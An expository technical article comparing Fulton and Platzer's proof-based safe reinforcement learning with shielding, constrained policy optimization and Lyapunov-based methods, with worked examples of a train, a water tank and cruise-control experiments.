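# Fulton and Platzer's proof-based safe reinforcement learning compared with shielding, constrained learning, Lyapunov methods and reachability analysis

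## How does Fulton and Platzer's method work, and what does it prove?

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error where some errors are unacceptable, such as a car hitting the one in front or a train running past the end of its permitted track. Most learning algorithms do not guarantee the safety of the actions they try during learning or of the controller they end up with. Testing alone cannot provide that guarantee on open roads, because there are too many situations to try. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) proposed proof-based safe learning to provide it. An engineer writes a physical model and a simple controller, then proves, with a computer checking each step, that the controller keeps the model out of unsafe states. A learning agent then chooses only among the actions that the proof covers.

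Other researchers were pursuing the same goal using shields built from temporal logic, limits on expected cost, Lyapunov functions and reachability analysis. The methods differ mainly in what a designer has to assume about the world and what kind of guarantee they provide.

### Learning agents and hybrid systems

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximizes its long-run reward. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step.

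Q-learning, the algorithm in Fulton and Platzer's experiments, keeps a table with an entry for each state-action pair. The entry estimates the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent will collect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step, the agent updates the entry using the reward it received and the state it reached. Much of Q-learning's appeal is that it needs no model of the environment, but an unaided agent has to experience a crash to learn which action causes it.

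Cars, trains and aircraft are hybrid systems because their software makes decisions at separate moments while the machines move continuously, as differential equations describe. Platzer developed differential dynamic logic (dL) for stating and proving facts about such systems, and Fulton co-authored KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that checks dL proofs. Engineers have applied KeYmaera X to obstacle avoidance in ground robots, railway control and ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Platzer advised Fulton's 2018 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Verifiably Safe Autonomy for Cyber-Physical Systems*, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Nathan Fulton* entry.

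### A proof about a train

A safety theorem in dL usually has this form:

`init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe`

Here `ctrl` is the control program and `plant` is the set of differential equations. The semicolon means "and then", the star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the system starts in a state satisfying `init`, then `safe` holds however many times the controller decides and the machine moves. The plant may stop at any moment before the next decision, so the formula also covers the moments between decisions.

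The proof uses induction because the system has infinitely many possible runs. It needs a loop invariant, a condition that the prover can show is true at the start, is preserved by each round of control and motion, and implies safety (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016, *ModelPlex*). Finding an invariant often takes human insight, and no algorithm can decide every dL formula. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe building these proofs with a mix of manual effort and heuristic automation.

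Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a compact example. A train at position x, moving at speed v, must not pass a point e. At least once every T seconds the controller picks one of two actions, braking at rate B or accelerating at rate A. It may always brake. It may accelerate only if

`x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e`

The left side is the sum of the train's position, the distance it covers during T seconds of acceleration, and the distance it then needs to stop from its new, higher speed. For example, if a train is travelling at 10 metres per second, with T = 1 second, A = 1 and B = 2 metres per second squared, it covers 10.5 metres while accelerating and reaches 11 metres per second. It then needs 30.25 metres to stop, which brings the total to 40.75 metres. The train may therefore accelerate if it has 41 metres of track left,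 but it must brake if it has only 40, even though it could stop from its present speed in 25.

The invariant is `x + v²/(2B) ≤ e`, which means the train could still stop in time if it braked now. This implies safety because the stopping distance, `v²/(2B)`, is never negative. Braking preserves the invariant because each metre travelled reduces the stopping distance by a metre, so the sum stays constant. Acceleration increases the sum, but the guard permits it exactly when the invariant would still hold after T seconds of acceleration, when the sum is largest.

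At 41 metres the proof permits both actions. A train that always brakes would satisfy the theorem but never reach its destination. In the slides for their talk, Fulton and Platzer write that verified control policies typically determine "what is safe", not "what is useful". They treat choosing among the safe actions as an optimisation problem and leave it to the learning agent, which in the train's case could learn to favour speed, energy efficiency or passenger comfort.

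### From the proof to two runtime checks

So far the theorem is about a model. Applying it to a machine requires a test of whether the machine is behaving as the model allows, and the test must be fast enough to run at every control decision. Checking the safety condition directly would be too late, because that condition fails only once the train has passed e. Mitsch and Platzer point out that checking the invariant is also too late, because once the invariant fails, the proof no longer covers even the verified controller.

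ModelPlex, their method, instead checks whether some run of the model leads from the state before a transition to the state after it. In dL, this check is written `⟨ctrl; plant⟩ (x = x⁺ and v = v⁺)`, where the angle brackets mean "after at least one run" and x⁺ and v⁺ are the newly measured values. This formula would be a perfect monitor, but evaluating it means solving differential equations and searching through choices while the train is moving.

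KeYmaera X therefore does that work beforehand by trying to prove the formula. It reduces the loop to a single pass, turns each choice into an "or" and each test into its condition, replaces the differential equations with their solution, and eliminates the remaining quantifiers. The proof cannot be completed because not every pair of states fits the model. The monitor is the unproved remainder, an arithmetic formula about the measured numbers. Whenever this formula is true at runtime, it completes the proof for that step of that run. The time needed to evaluate it grows in proportion to its length, whereas deciding in advance whether such a formula holds for all values can take doubly exponential time.

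For the controller monitor, ModelPlex drops the motion by letting the differential equations run for zero time. The train's controller monitor then comes to this:

`x⁺ = x and v⁺ = v and (a⁺ = −B, or a⁺ = A and the acceleration guard holds)`

The model monitor covers the whole round, including the physics:

`a⁺ is a permitted choice, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T, v ≥ 0, v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ ≥ 0, and x⁺ = x + vt⁺ + a⁺(t⁺)²/2`

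If the train accelerates for one second from 10 metres per second and the sensors then measure a distance of 12 metres instead of the predicted 10.5, the controller monitor passes but the model monitor fails.

Real hardware would constantly deviate from exact equations like these, so designers build tolerance into the model. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer add a bounded disturbance to a car's acceleration and compute the stopping distance for the worst case. A model is accurate in this sense if the range of behaviour it permits includes what actually happens. A wider range makes the model more robust but the controller more cautious. However much tolerance the model has, the model monitor compares states only after the fact, when a deviation may already have made the system unsafe. ModelPlex has another monitor that predicts the effects of bounded deviations, but Fulton and Platzer's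 learning algorithm does not use it.

### Justified speculative control

The algorithm, justified speculative control (JSC), wraps around any reinforcement learning method that supplies two functions: `choose`, which picks an action from a set, and `update`, which records what happened. In the listing below, CM is the controller monitor, MM is the model monitor, A is the set of all actions and E is the environment.

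```
1  prev := curr := init;  last := no action
2  while not done(curr):
3      if MM(prev, last, curr):
4          u := choose(actions a in A with CM(a, curr))
5      else:
6          u := choose(A)
7      prev := curr;  last := u
8      curr := E(u, prev)
9      update(prev, u, curr)
```

Line 1 puts the system in its initial state and records that nothing has happened yet, so the first model check passes trivially. Line 2 repeats the rest until the run ends. Line 3 tests whether the most recent change of state fits the model. If it does, line 4 lets the agent pick only from the actions that the verified controller allows; otherwise, line 6 lets it pick any action. Lines 7 and 8 store the old state and the chosen action and carry the action out, and line 9 lets the agent learn from the result. (The published listing never updates the stored action, which must be a slip, because the formal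 definition uses the last action taken.) The loop assumes that line 4 always finds at least one action. This holds for the train, since it may always brake. In the formal version, a process with no permitted action stops.

Line 6 departs from the original ModelPlex design, in which a failed monitor triggers a fallback action from the verified controller. JSC instead lifts the restriction to "safe" actions, because those actions were proved safe only in the model that has just turned out to be wrong. An action that avoids an obstacle in the model may cause a collision in reality. The method's name refers to this step, in which the agent speculates and the model's failure justifies doing so.

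This choice also changes the effect of a false alarm. ModelPlex sometimes simplifies a monitor into a stricter one, which may reject transitions the model allows. With a safe fallback, such a false alarm only makes the system more cautious. Under JSC, it would let the agent take unverified actions, so Fulton and Platzer limit their guarantee to environments in which the model monitor never fails.

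The safety theorem assumes that `init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe` is valid, that both monitors come from this formula, and that the model describes the environment accurately. Under these assumptions, every state that the learning process reaches satisfies `safe`. Fulton and Platzer call a model accurate if, for every state and every action that `ctrl` permits there, `plant` permits the environment's actual response. They include this condition in a definition and in the theorem's title but not in the formal statement, so a reader who looks only at the formula could think the result is much stronger than it is.

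Given the invariant, the proof is short. The first state satisfies `init`, and therefore the invariant. Suppose the current state satisfies the invariant and the model monitor has passed. The agent can then pick only an action that `ctrl` permits, and because the model is accurate, the environment responds in a way that `plant` permits. The step is therefore one run of `ctrl; plant`, which preserves the invariant, and the invariant implies safety. The proof does not depend on the reward, on how `choose` picks an action or on what `update` stores, so the agent would be safe from its first training step whether it used a Q-table, a deep neural network or random choice. Fulton and Platzer extend the result to policies extracted after training, provided that a known-safe fallback policy is available.

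The argument doesn't use the MDP's probabilities either. *Safe AI for CPS* defends this choice on the grounds that a disturbance with a 5% probability may still occur at some point in a long drive, so the safety analysis has to cover every outcome the model allows. The resulting guarantee is absolute within the model, but it doesn't cover how well the agent performs its task.

### The cruise-control experiments

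Fulton and Platzer tested JSC on a simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows a leader along a straight line and must not hit it. The state is the gap between the cars and their relative speed. They discretized both so that a Q-table could store them. The follower has three options. It may always choose the relative acceleration that opens the gap. It may close the gap only if there is room, which a guard like the train's checks, and it may hold the relative speed constant only when that speed is zero.

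Fulton and Platzer trained one Q-learner with JSC and one without it, then ran each learned policy from every starting state except those where a crash was unavoidable. A run counted as "steady" if the follower neither crashed nor lost track of the leader. In a second experiment, they deliberately broke the accuracy condition by shifting the gap by two units with 5% probability.

| Environment | Training steps | JSC: crash | JSC: fell behind | JSC: steady | Q-learning: crash | Q-learning: fell behind | Q-learning: steady |
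|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches model | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| Matches model | 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| Matches model | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Injected errors | 1,000 | 3 | 12,539 | 306 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
| Injected errors | 10,000 | 7 | 12,502 | 339 | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| Injected errors | 100,000 | 5 | 12,359 | 484 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

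Each row covers 12,848 starting states. JSC never crashed when the environment matched the model, as the theorem predicts, so this result mainly confirms that the implementation is sound.

The other columns of the table show weaker results than the paper describes. Fulton and Platzer write that JSC met "significantly fewer fall-behind states" than ordinary Q-learning, but their table shows that it met more, 12,559 against 2,162 after 1,000 steps. They are right that JSC produced more steady runs, 289 against 42, but 289 is only about 2% of the starts. The learned policy was very cautious, and from nearly 98% of starting states it avoided a collision by letting the leader get away. With a hundred times more training, the share of steady runs rose but stayed below 4%. The model's rules may have encouraged this caution, since the only action that is always available is the one that opens the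 gap. Fulton and Platzer note that a controller could choose that action every time and be safe but inefficient.

The comparison also uses a weak baseline. Plain Q-learning crashed from 83% of starting states after 1,000 steps and from 82% after 100,000, so it had barely learned the task. Fulton and Platzer interpret the steady runs as a sign that JSC makes learning more efficient, and say that this deserves further study. Because the baseline is so poor, the result gives little idea of how JSC would compare with a competent learner, or how much the safety restriction reduces performance.

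With injected errors, JSC crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states and plain Q-learning from more than 10,500. Fulton and Platzer attribute all of the JSC crashes to the simulated faults. They also tested a variant that changes what happens when the model monitor fails. It replaces the monitor's yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how far the observed state is from the model's prediction, and rewards the agent for reducing that distance, which should steer it back to states where the proof applies. At a perturbation of 5%, the variant crashed from 2 starting states and ordinary JSC from 3; at 25%, the counts were 16 and 18, and at 50%, 34 and 41. (Fulton and Platzer's slides give 24 instead of 34.) The variant crashed from fewer states at all three settings, but the differences are small among thousands of starts, and the paper gives only one figure for each setting, with no measure of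 variation between training runs.

No theorem covers these off-model results, which were measured in one simple simulator with one kind of error. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge in *Safe AI for CPS* that the guarantee no longer holds once the model is wrong, unless the deviation stays within known bounds. The paper also sketches a version of the algorithm that works with several candidate models instead of one.

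## How does shielding differ from the proof-based method?

Proof-based safe learning requires someone to prove a theorem about differential equations. Shielding builds a similar filter on an agent's actions automatically, if a designer can describe the environment with a finite number of states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute this filter, called a shield, before learning starts. The shield blocks any action after which the agent might be unable to avoid breaking a written safety rule. Bloem and others had proposed shields for systems in general in 2015, and the 2018 paper adapts them to learning agents.

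### From a safety rule to a game

The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false statements. `G p` means p holds at every step, and `X p` means p holds at the next step. Shielding handles safety rules, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. For example, "the tank never overflows" is a safety rule, but "the tank eventually fills" is not, because an unfilled tank could always fill later.

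Standard algorithms turn the rule into an automaton, a finite machine that reads one observation and one action per step and enters an error state when the rule is broken. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a second automaton that describes which observations can follow which actions. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do, but it may also include things that never happen. It contains no probabilities and can omit whatever is irrelevant to the rule, so a small abstraction can represent an MDP with infinitely many states.

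An algorithm then combines the two automata into a game between the environment and the system. Each game state pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the abstraction. In each round, the environment picks an observation and the system responds with an action. The system wins if play never reaches the rule automaton's error state as long as the environment follows the abstraction.

To solve the game, the algorithm starts with every state that does not break the rule. It deletes any state where some observation would leave the system without an action that leads to a remaining state. Each deletion can make other states unsafe, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. The states that remain form the winning region, and the shield allows an action exactly when it keeps the game inside that region.

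The algorithm also deletes earlier states from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding an unsafe one. For a car heading for a cliff, these include every state in which it is already too late to brake. The winning region therefore serves the same purpose as the loop invariant in the train proof, but the algorithm finds it without human help. The winning region also guarantees that the agent always has at least one permitted action, which must be assumed in the JSC listing.

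### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot water tank. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule is:

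```
G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)
and G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))
and G((close and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))
```

The second line means that whenever an open valve closes, it stays closed for two more steps. The third line is the same rule for opening.

The rule automaton needs six working states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one, two, or at least three seconds. The abstraction has 100 working states, one for each litre of water level. The game has 602 states, made up of the 600 pairs of these working states, one state for all violations of the rule, and one for any tank behaviour that the abstraction rules out.

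Suppose the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres and the valve has been open for three seconds. If the agent closes the valve, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres could drain. The level could then fall below 1 litre, outside the automaton's allowed range of 1 to 99 litres, which is slightly stricter than the formula's. The shield therefore keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Similarly, opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres.

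The permitted actions also depend on history. At 50 litres, the agent may close a valve that has been open for three seconds but not one that opened a second ago.

### Minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, given the abstraction. At 3.5 litres, closing the valve would be harmless if nobody were drawing water. But a tank that loses a litre every second also fits the abstraction and everything the agent has observed, and in that tank closing the valve could make a violation unavoidable. The general proof constructs such an environment for every blocked action by giving a positive probability to each outcome the abstraction allows. Any shield that has to be safe in all environments fitting the abstraction must therefore block the same actions. A coarser abstraction fits more environments, so the shield has to block more.

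Fulton and Platzer's theorem provides no comparable result. Their monitors can raise false alarms, and the verified controller may be stricter than necessary. For example, if an engineer doubled the safety margin in the train's acceleration guard, the safety proof would still hold.

### Shields before and after the agent

The longer version of the shielding paper describes two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, much as JSC does with its controller monitor. A post-posed shield comes after the agent and replaces an action only if it is unsafe. This arrangement works even with a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

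When a shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from the action it chose but did not carry out. The designer can penalize the blocked action or assign it the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

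Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. For this to hold, the agent generally has to observe the shield's internal state, and a post-posed shield has to choose replacement actions by a fixed rule.

The two versions of the paper report these experiments:

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result |
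|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | About 2 seconds | Safe, and tended to learn faster than without a shield |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Safe, but only one of four shielded variants found the best path |
| Car driving around a block | 2 seconds | Never crashed; the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Water tank | Under 1 second | Reached the best policy much sooner than without a shield |
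| Pac-Man-like maze | Under 7 seconds | Cleared the maze from the first episode |
| Seaquest, an Atari game | Not reported | Obeyed both rules, with no change in learning performance |

As with JSC, the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the software works. The evidence on learning speed is more informative than that from Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control experiment. In the tank task, the unshielded agents also reached the best policy, so they are a reasonable baseline. On the 15×9 grid, the variant that found the best path ranked three actions and received no penalties for blocked ones. A poor choice of feedback can therefore reduce performance even when the shield keeps the agent safe.

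These settings were easy for a shield, though. The grid worlds used exact abstractions. In Seaquest, the agent's only input was the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A physical system would need sensors for such quantities.

### What each method asks of the designer

A shield can be synthesized automatically only once the abstraction exists, and Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the designer has built a correct one. Building one is easy for the tank, whose flow rates have simple limits. For the train, the designer would have to divide position and speed into cells and show, for each cell and action, which other cells the train could reach before the next decision. Showing this requires reasoning about differential equations, which dL is designed for. Shielding does not require a person to supply an invariant,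 but justifying the abstraction for a continuous system may take similar work.

The methods also treat time differently. An LTL rule applies to a sequence of observations, so a shield covers the moments between them only if the abstraction accounts for what can happen then. The train theorem covers those moments directly. LTL expresses rules about history naturally, whereas the theorem concerns the states a system can reach. To state the valve rule in dL, an engineer would have to add by hand a variable that times how long the valve has kept its setting. The translation from LTL to an automaton adds the necessary memory automatically.

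Shielding becomes harder as the game grows. Dividing the tank's level into tenths of a litre would raise the number of game states from 602 to 6,002. Two such tanks sharing a water supply would need about 360,000 states at the original resolution, because every state of one tank can occur with every state of the other. Leaving out details that don't affect safety reduces the number of states, which is why a shield for an Atari game can ignore the millions of possible screens.

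A dL proof does not get longer as numerical resolution increases, because it treats the train's position as a real number. A single proof covers every positive braking rate and every track length. Proofs get harder when the motion is more complicated, more variables interact or an invariant is difficult to find. A shield is therefore likely to be easier for a small discrete problem with complicated rules about sequences of events, while a dL proof is likely to be easier for a machine whose motion follows a few well-understood equations.

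Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons for building on dL. They are interested in hybrid systems. They want models that people can understand, and they consider differential equations easier to explain than large state machines. Most importantly, they say, they need to modify a model and its safety proof together. This third reason matters mainly for their later work on learning with several possible models. For a single fixed model, the case for dL depends on the first two reasons, and both are weak when the environment is already discrete.

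### When the environment breaks the rules

Both guarantees depend on a correct description of the environment. Suppose a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres in a second, which the abstraction rules out. The game then moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise" state, where the system has won whatever happens next. The shield allows every action from then on, including closing the valve on a nearly empty tank.

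This convention prevents the environment from winning the game by doing something physically impossible, since the system only has to play well against environments that match the abstraction. But it also means that the shield stops protecting the agent when the designer's assumptions fail.

JSC also allows any action in this case, but only until the latest state change fits the model again. It then restricts actions again, but the safety guarantee may not return, because the proof applies only if the system is still in a state that satisfies the invariant.

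Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the main downside of their method is that "some approximate model of when which action is unsafe needs to be available." They argue that this is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state, because an agent without a model could not know which actions are allowed. The same argument applies to Fulton and Platzer's method, although it needs a different kind of model. Without a model, neither method can protect an agent from its first action onward.

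### Which method came first?

The dates don't support Fulton and Platzer's broad claim, in their 2018 paper, that JSC is the "first approach toward provably safe Reinforcement Learning". Alshiekh and colleagues posted their paper online in August 2017 and revised it on 3 September. It already contained proofs that a shielded agent obeys its rule during and after learning. Fulton and Platzer's technical report with their full proofs is dated 2017, with no month, so it's unclear which was public first. Both papers appeared at the 2018 AAAI conference and neither cites the other, which suggests the two groups worked independently.

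Alshiekh and colleagues discuss an earlier method, by Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), that combined strict correctness guarantees with reinforcement learning but did not work with the function approximation that larger problems require. Fulton and Platzer have a better case for the narrower claim that they were the first to transfer a computer-checked proof about a hybrid system to a learning agent. In their 2019 paper, they list shielding beside JSC as a method that provides formal safety guarantees, and *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also classes both as "formally constrained reinforcement learning".

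### Shields that allow some risk

The original shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to an unavoidable violation. JSC is equally strict within its model. In many settings every action carries some risk, so researchers have developed shields meant to keep the probability of a violation below a limit.

A common version of shielding, the δ-shield, compares an action's risk with that of the safest action available and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not guarantee any limit on the overall risk. Each action can pass this test while the risks add up to more than the designer intended.

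They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee a probability limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their counterexample works like a fair coin toss that sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the designer accepts a 50% chance of death. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, whichever it is, stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always kills the agent. The agent's action in one room doesn't reveal what it would have done in the other, so a shield that allows both of the safe policies must also allow the deadly one.

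Heck and colleagues propose several compromises, all for an MDP whose transition probabilities are known:

- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths that the agent did not take. It keeps the risk within the limit for every policy, but in experiments it permitted the same actions as the original shield.
- An optimistic shield assumes the best about those paths. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weaker.
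- A saturated shield keeps the risk within the limit and allows as many policies as it can without breaking that guarantee. In the coin example, it would allow the fatal action in one room and forbid it in the other.

No algorithm computes a saturated shield outright, so Heck and colleagues build shields step by step from recorded or ongoing runs. These shields are safe at every stage and gradually approach saturation, but they may need many recorded histories to become permissive.

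*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the designer knows the transition probabilities. The method estimates them from sampled transitions and puts a range around each estimate, wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen level of confidence. The shield then protects against the worst combination of values within those ranges.

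The ranges contain the true probabilities with the chosen confidence. If they do, every policy the shield allows is guaranteed to satisfy the LTL safety rule with at least the required probability, both during and after learning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield allows every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the ranges.

This second result is consistent with the impossibility proof because their shield requires more information from the agent. It gives the agent a risk budget, and with each action the agent must declare what budget it will carry into each possible next state. The expected budget after the step, in the worst case, must not exceed the current one. In the coin example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and can assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, or the reverse. This allows either safe policy but rules out the deadly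 one, which would need a budget of 1 in both rooms.

In experiments, these shields kept agents safe in environments with unknown probabilities, and the agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew. Agents whose shields used single estimates instead of ranges sometimes violated the safety limit. The method needs data collected before the shield exists, either from earlier runs or from a simulator. Earlier runs may have exposed the system to the risks the shield is meant to prevent. With simulator data, the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the simulator's probabilities match the real ones.

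## What do constrained learning, Lyapunov methods and reachability analysis guarantee instead?

Fulton and Platzer's theorem covers every run of an accurately modelled system. Much other research on safe reinforcement learning settles for a guarantee about the average run. Its standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. A constrained MDP adds a cost to each step, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a limit d on the expected total. The agent then has to solve this problem:

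`choose π to maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d`

Here π is the policy and E is the average over everything that could happen in an episode.

If the limit is 0.01 crashes per episode, a policy that crashes in one episode out of 100 satisfies the constraint. Over 10,000 episodes it will crash about 100 times, whereas the JSC theorem would allow no crashes.

Setting the limit d to zero rules out crashes in theory, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if crashes have probability zero. But an agent that estimates costs from experience cannot confirm that the average is zero. Even after 10,000 episodes without a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. Many algorithms also discount later costs as they discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a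 crash, so a limit on discounted costs can allow more crashes than the same limit on undiscounted costs.

### Learning to stay under a cost limit

If the MDP is finite and the designer knows its probabilities, linear programming can find the best policy within the cost limit. Otherwise the agent has to learn one. The most common approach, the Lagrangian method, trains the agent to maximize reward minus λ times cost, where λ is an adjustable weight. After each round of training, the algorithm raises λ if the average cost was above the limit and lowers it if it was below.

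The penalty therefore increases only after the agent has broken the limit. According to *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), the Lagrangian method is safe once the policy converges, but it guarantees nothing about the policies tried during training. Real training also stops after finitely many steps, so the final policy may not have converged. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) write in *PROSH* that Lagrangian methods do not formally guarantee safety during training or for the final policy.

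Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. Their algorithm, CPO, changes the policy in small steps. At each step it looks for the most rewarding new policy that meets the cost limit, using data from the old policy to estimate both reward and cost. The estimates become unreliable if the new policy visits very different states, so CPO also caps the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update of this kind satisfies:

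`expected cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²`

In this formula, δ is the cap on the change in policy and γ is the discount factor. ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is d + 1,400ε, which can be far above the limit.

The practical algorithm does not quite achieve even this bound, because it replaces the exact problem with a simpler approximation and estimates its terms from samples. If an update breaks the limit and the approximate problem has no solution, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit, but its steps would be too small to be useful.

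In the Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. CPO kept average violations near the allowed limit, even for a humanoid with 102 state variables. A Lagrangian method did worse with a four-legged robot. It roughly satisfied the constraint for about 350 rounds, but once the robot learned to run, violations rose faster than the method could increase the penalty for them.

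*PROSH* reports later experiments that are less favourable to CPO, and rates it unsafe on all six tasks. Its own method, ProSh, gives the agent a risk budget, much like the robust shields described earlier, but needs no model or previously collected data. A neural network called a critic learns to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the agent's planned mix of actions would exceed the budget, the shield shifts some of the probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost.

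Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost exceeds the initial budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.05, the bound allows an excess of 10, which equals the cost limit in four of the six tasks. The bound holds during training, but Δ may be large while the critic is untrained, and nobody can measure Δ across a continuous state space.

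In the experiments, ProSh stayed under the limit throughout training on two running tasks and after a few steps on two circling tasks. It was less reliable on two tasks that required steering around hazards. Only one competing method was safer on those tasks, and it earned almost no reward.

### Lyapunov functions as cost budgets

A Lyapunov function works like energy in a pendulum with friction. The pendulum loses energy as it swings, so it can never swing higher than it started, and eventually it hangs still. To prove this, an engineer only has to check that the energy falls at each moment, without calculating the whole motion. Researchers in safe learning have used this idea to limit penalties for unsafe behavior and to keep machines stable.

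Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to constrained MDPs. They look for a function L that is never negative, equals zero when the episode ends, and satisfies these conditions:

`c(x) + E[L(next state)] ≤ L(x) in every state x, and L(starting state) ≤ d`

Here c(x) is the cost of being in state x, and L(x) acts as a budget for the rest of the episode. The cost of the current step plus the expected budget at the next step must be at most the current budget. Adding up these inequalities over an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most d. This turns a constraint on the whole episode into a simple constraint on the action probabilities in each state.

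To build L, the algorithm needs a starting policy that already satisfies the limit. It calculates that policy's expected cost from each state and spreads the unused allowance over the episode. For example, if the limit is 5, the starting policy's expected cost is 3, and episodes last 100 steps, then the new policy gets an extra 0.02 per step. The algorithm finds the best policy within these budgets, uses it as the next starting policy and repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy stays within the limit and performs at least as well as the one before.

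The proof assumes that the algorithm can calculate expected costs exactly, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. Versions that use neural networks keep these properties only if the networks' errors are small. In the learning experiments, agents crossed a 25×25 grid with obstacles, starting from a randomized policy. Once an agent had found a safe policy, its later policies remained safe, while the Lagrangian agents were more likely to break the limit during training. Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee limits only the average cost, and in some of these tests a policy counted as safe if it drove through no more than five obstacles per episode on average.

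### Lyapunov functions as proofs of stability

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses Lyapunov functions to find a region of attraction. A controlled system that starts in this set of states stays in it and eventually settles at a target, such as a pendulum's upright position. If the policy decreases the Lyapunov function v at every state where v is at most c, those states form a region of attraction.

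Checking this requires knowing where each action leads. Berkenkamp and colleagues start with an approximate physical model and learn its errors using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of uncertainty to each prediction. The margin widens away from existing measurements. The algorithm accepts a state only if v would decrease even in the worst case within the margin. It then collects data inside the certified region, which narrows the margins and can enlarge the region. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) had already done this for a fixed controller, and the 2017 method also improves the policy.

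The method has several requirements:

- The system is deterministic, and there is a known limit on how sharply its behaviour can change between nearby states and actions (Lipschitz continuity). The policy must meet a similar condition.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the true behaviour lies within the model's margins for all states and actions, throughout learning.
- The designer supplies a Lyapunov function and a starting policy that is stable in at least a small region.

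A computer can test only finitely many states, so the check requires a slightly larger decrease at each grid point. The continuity condition then guarantees a decrease at the states in between.

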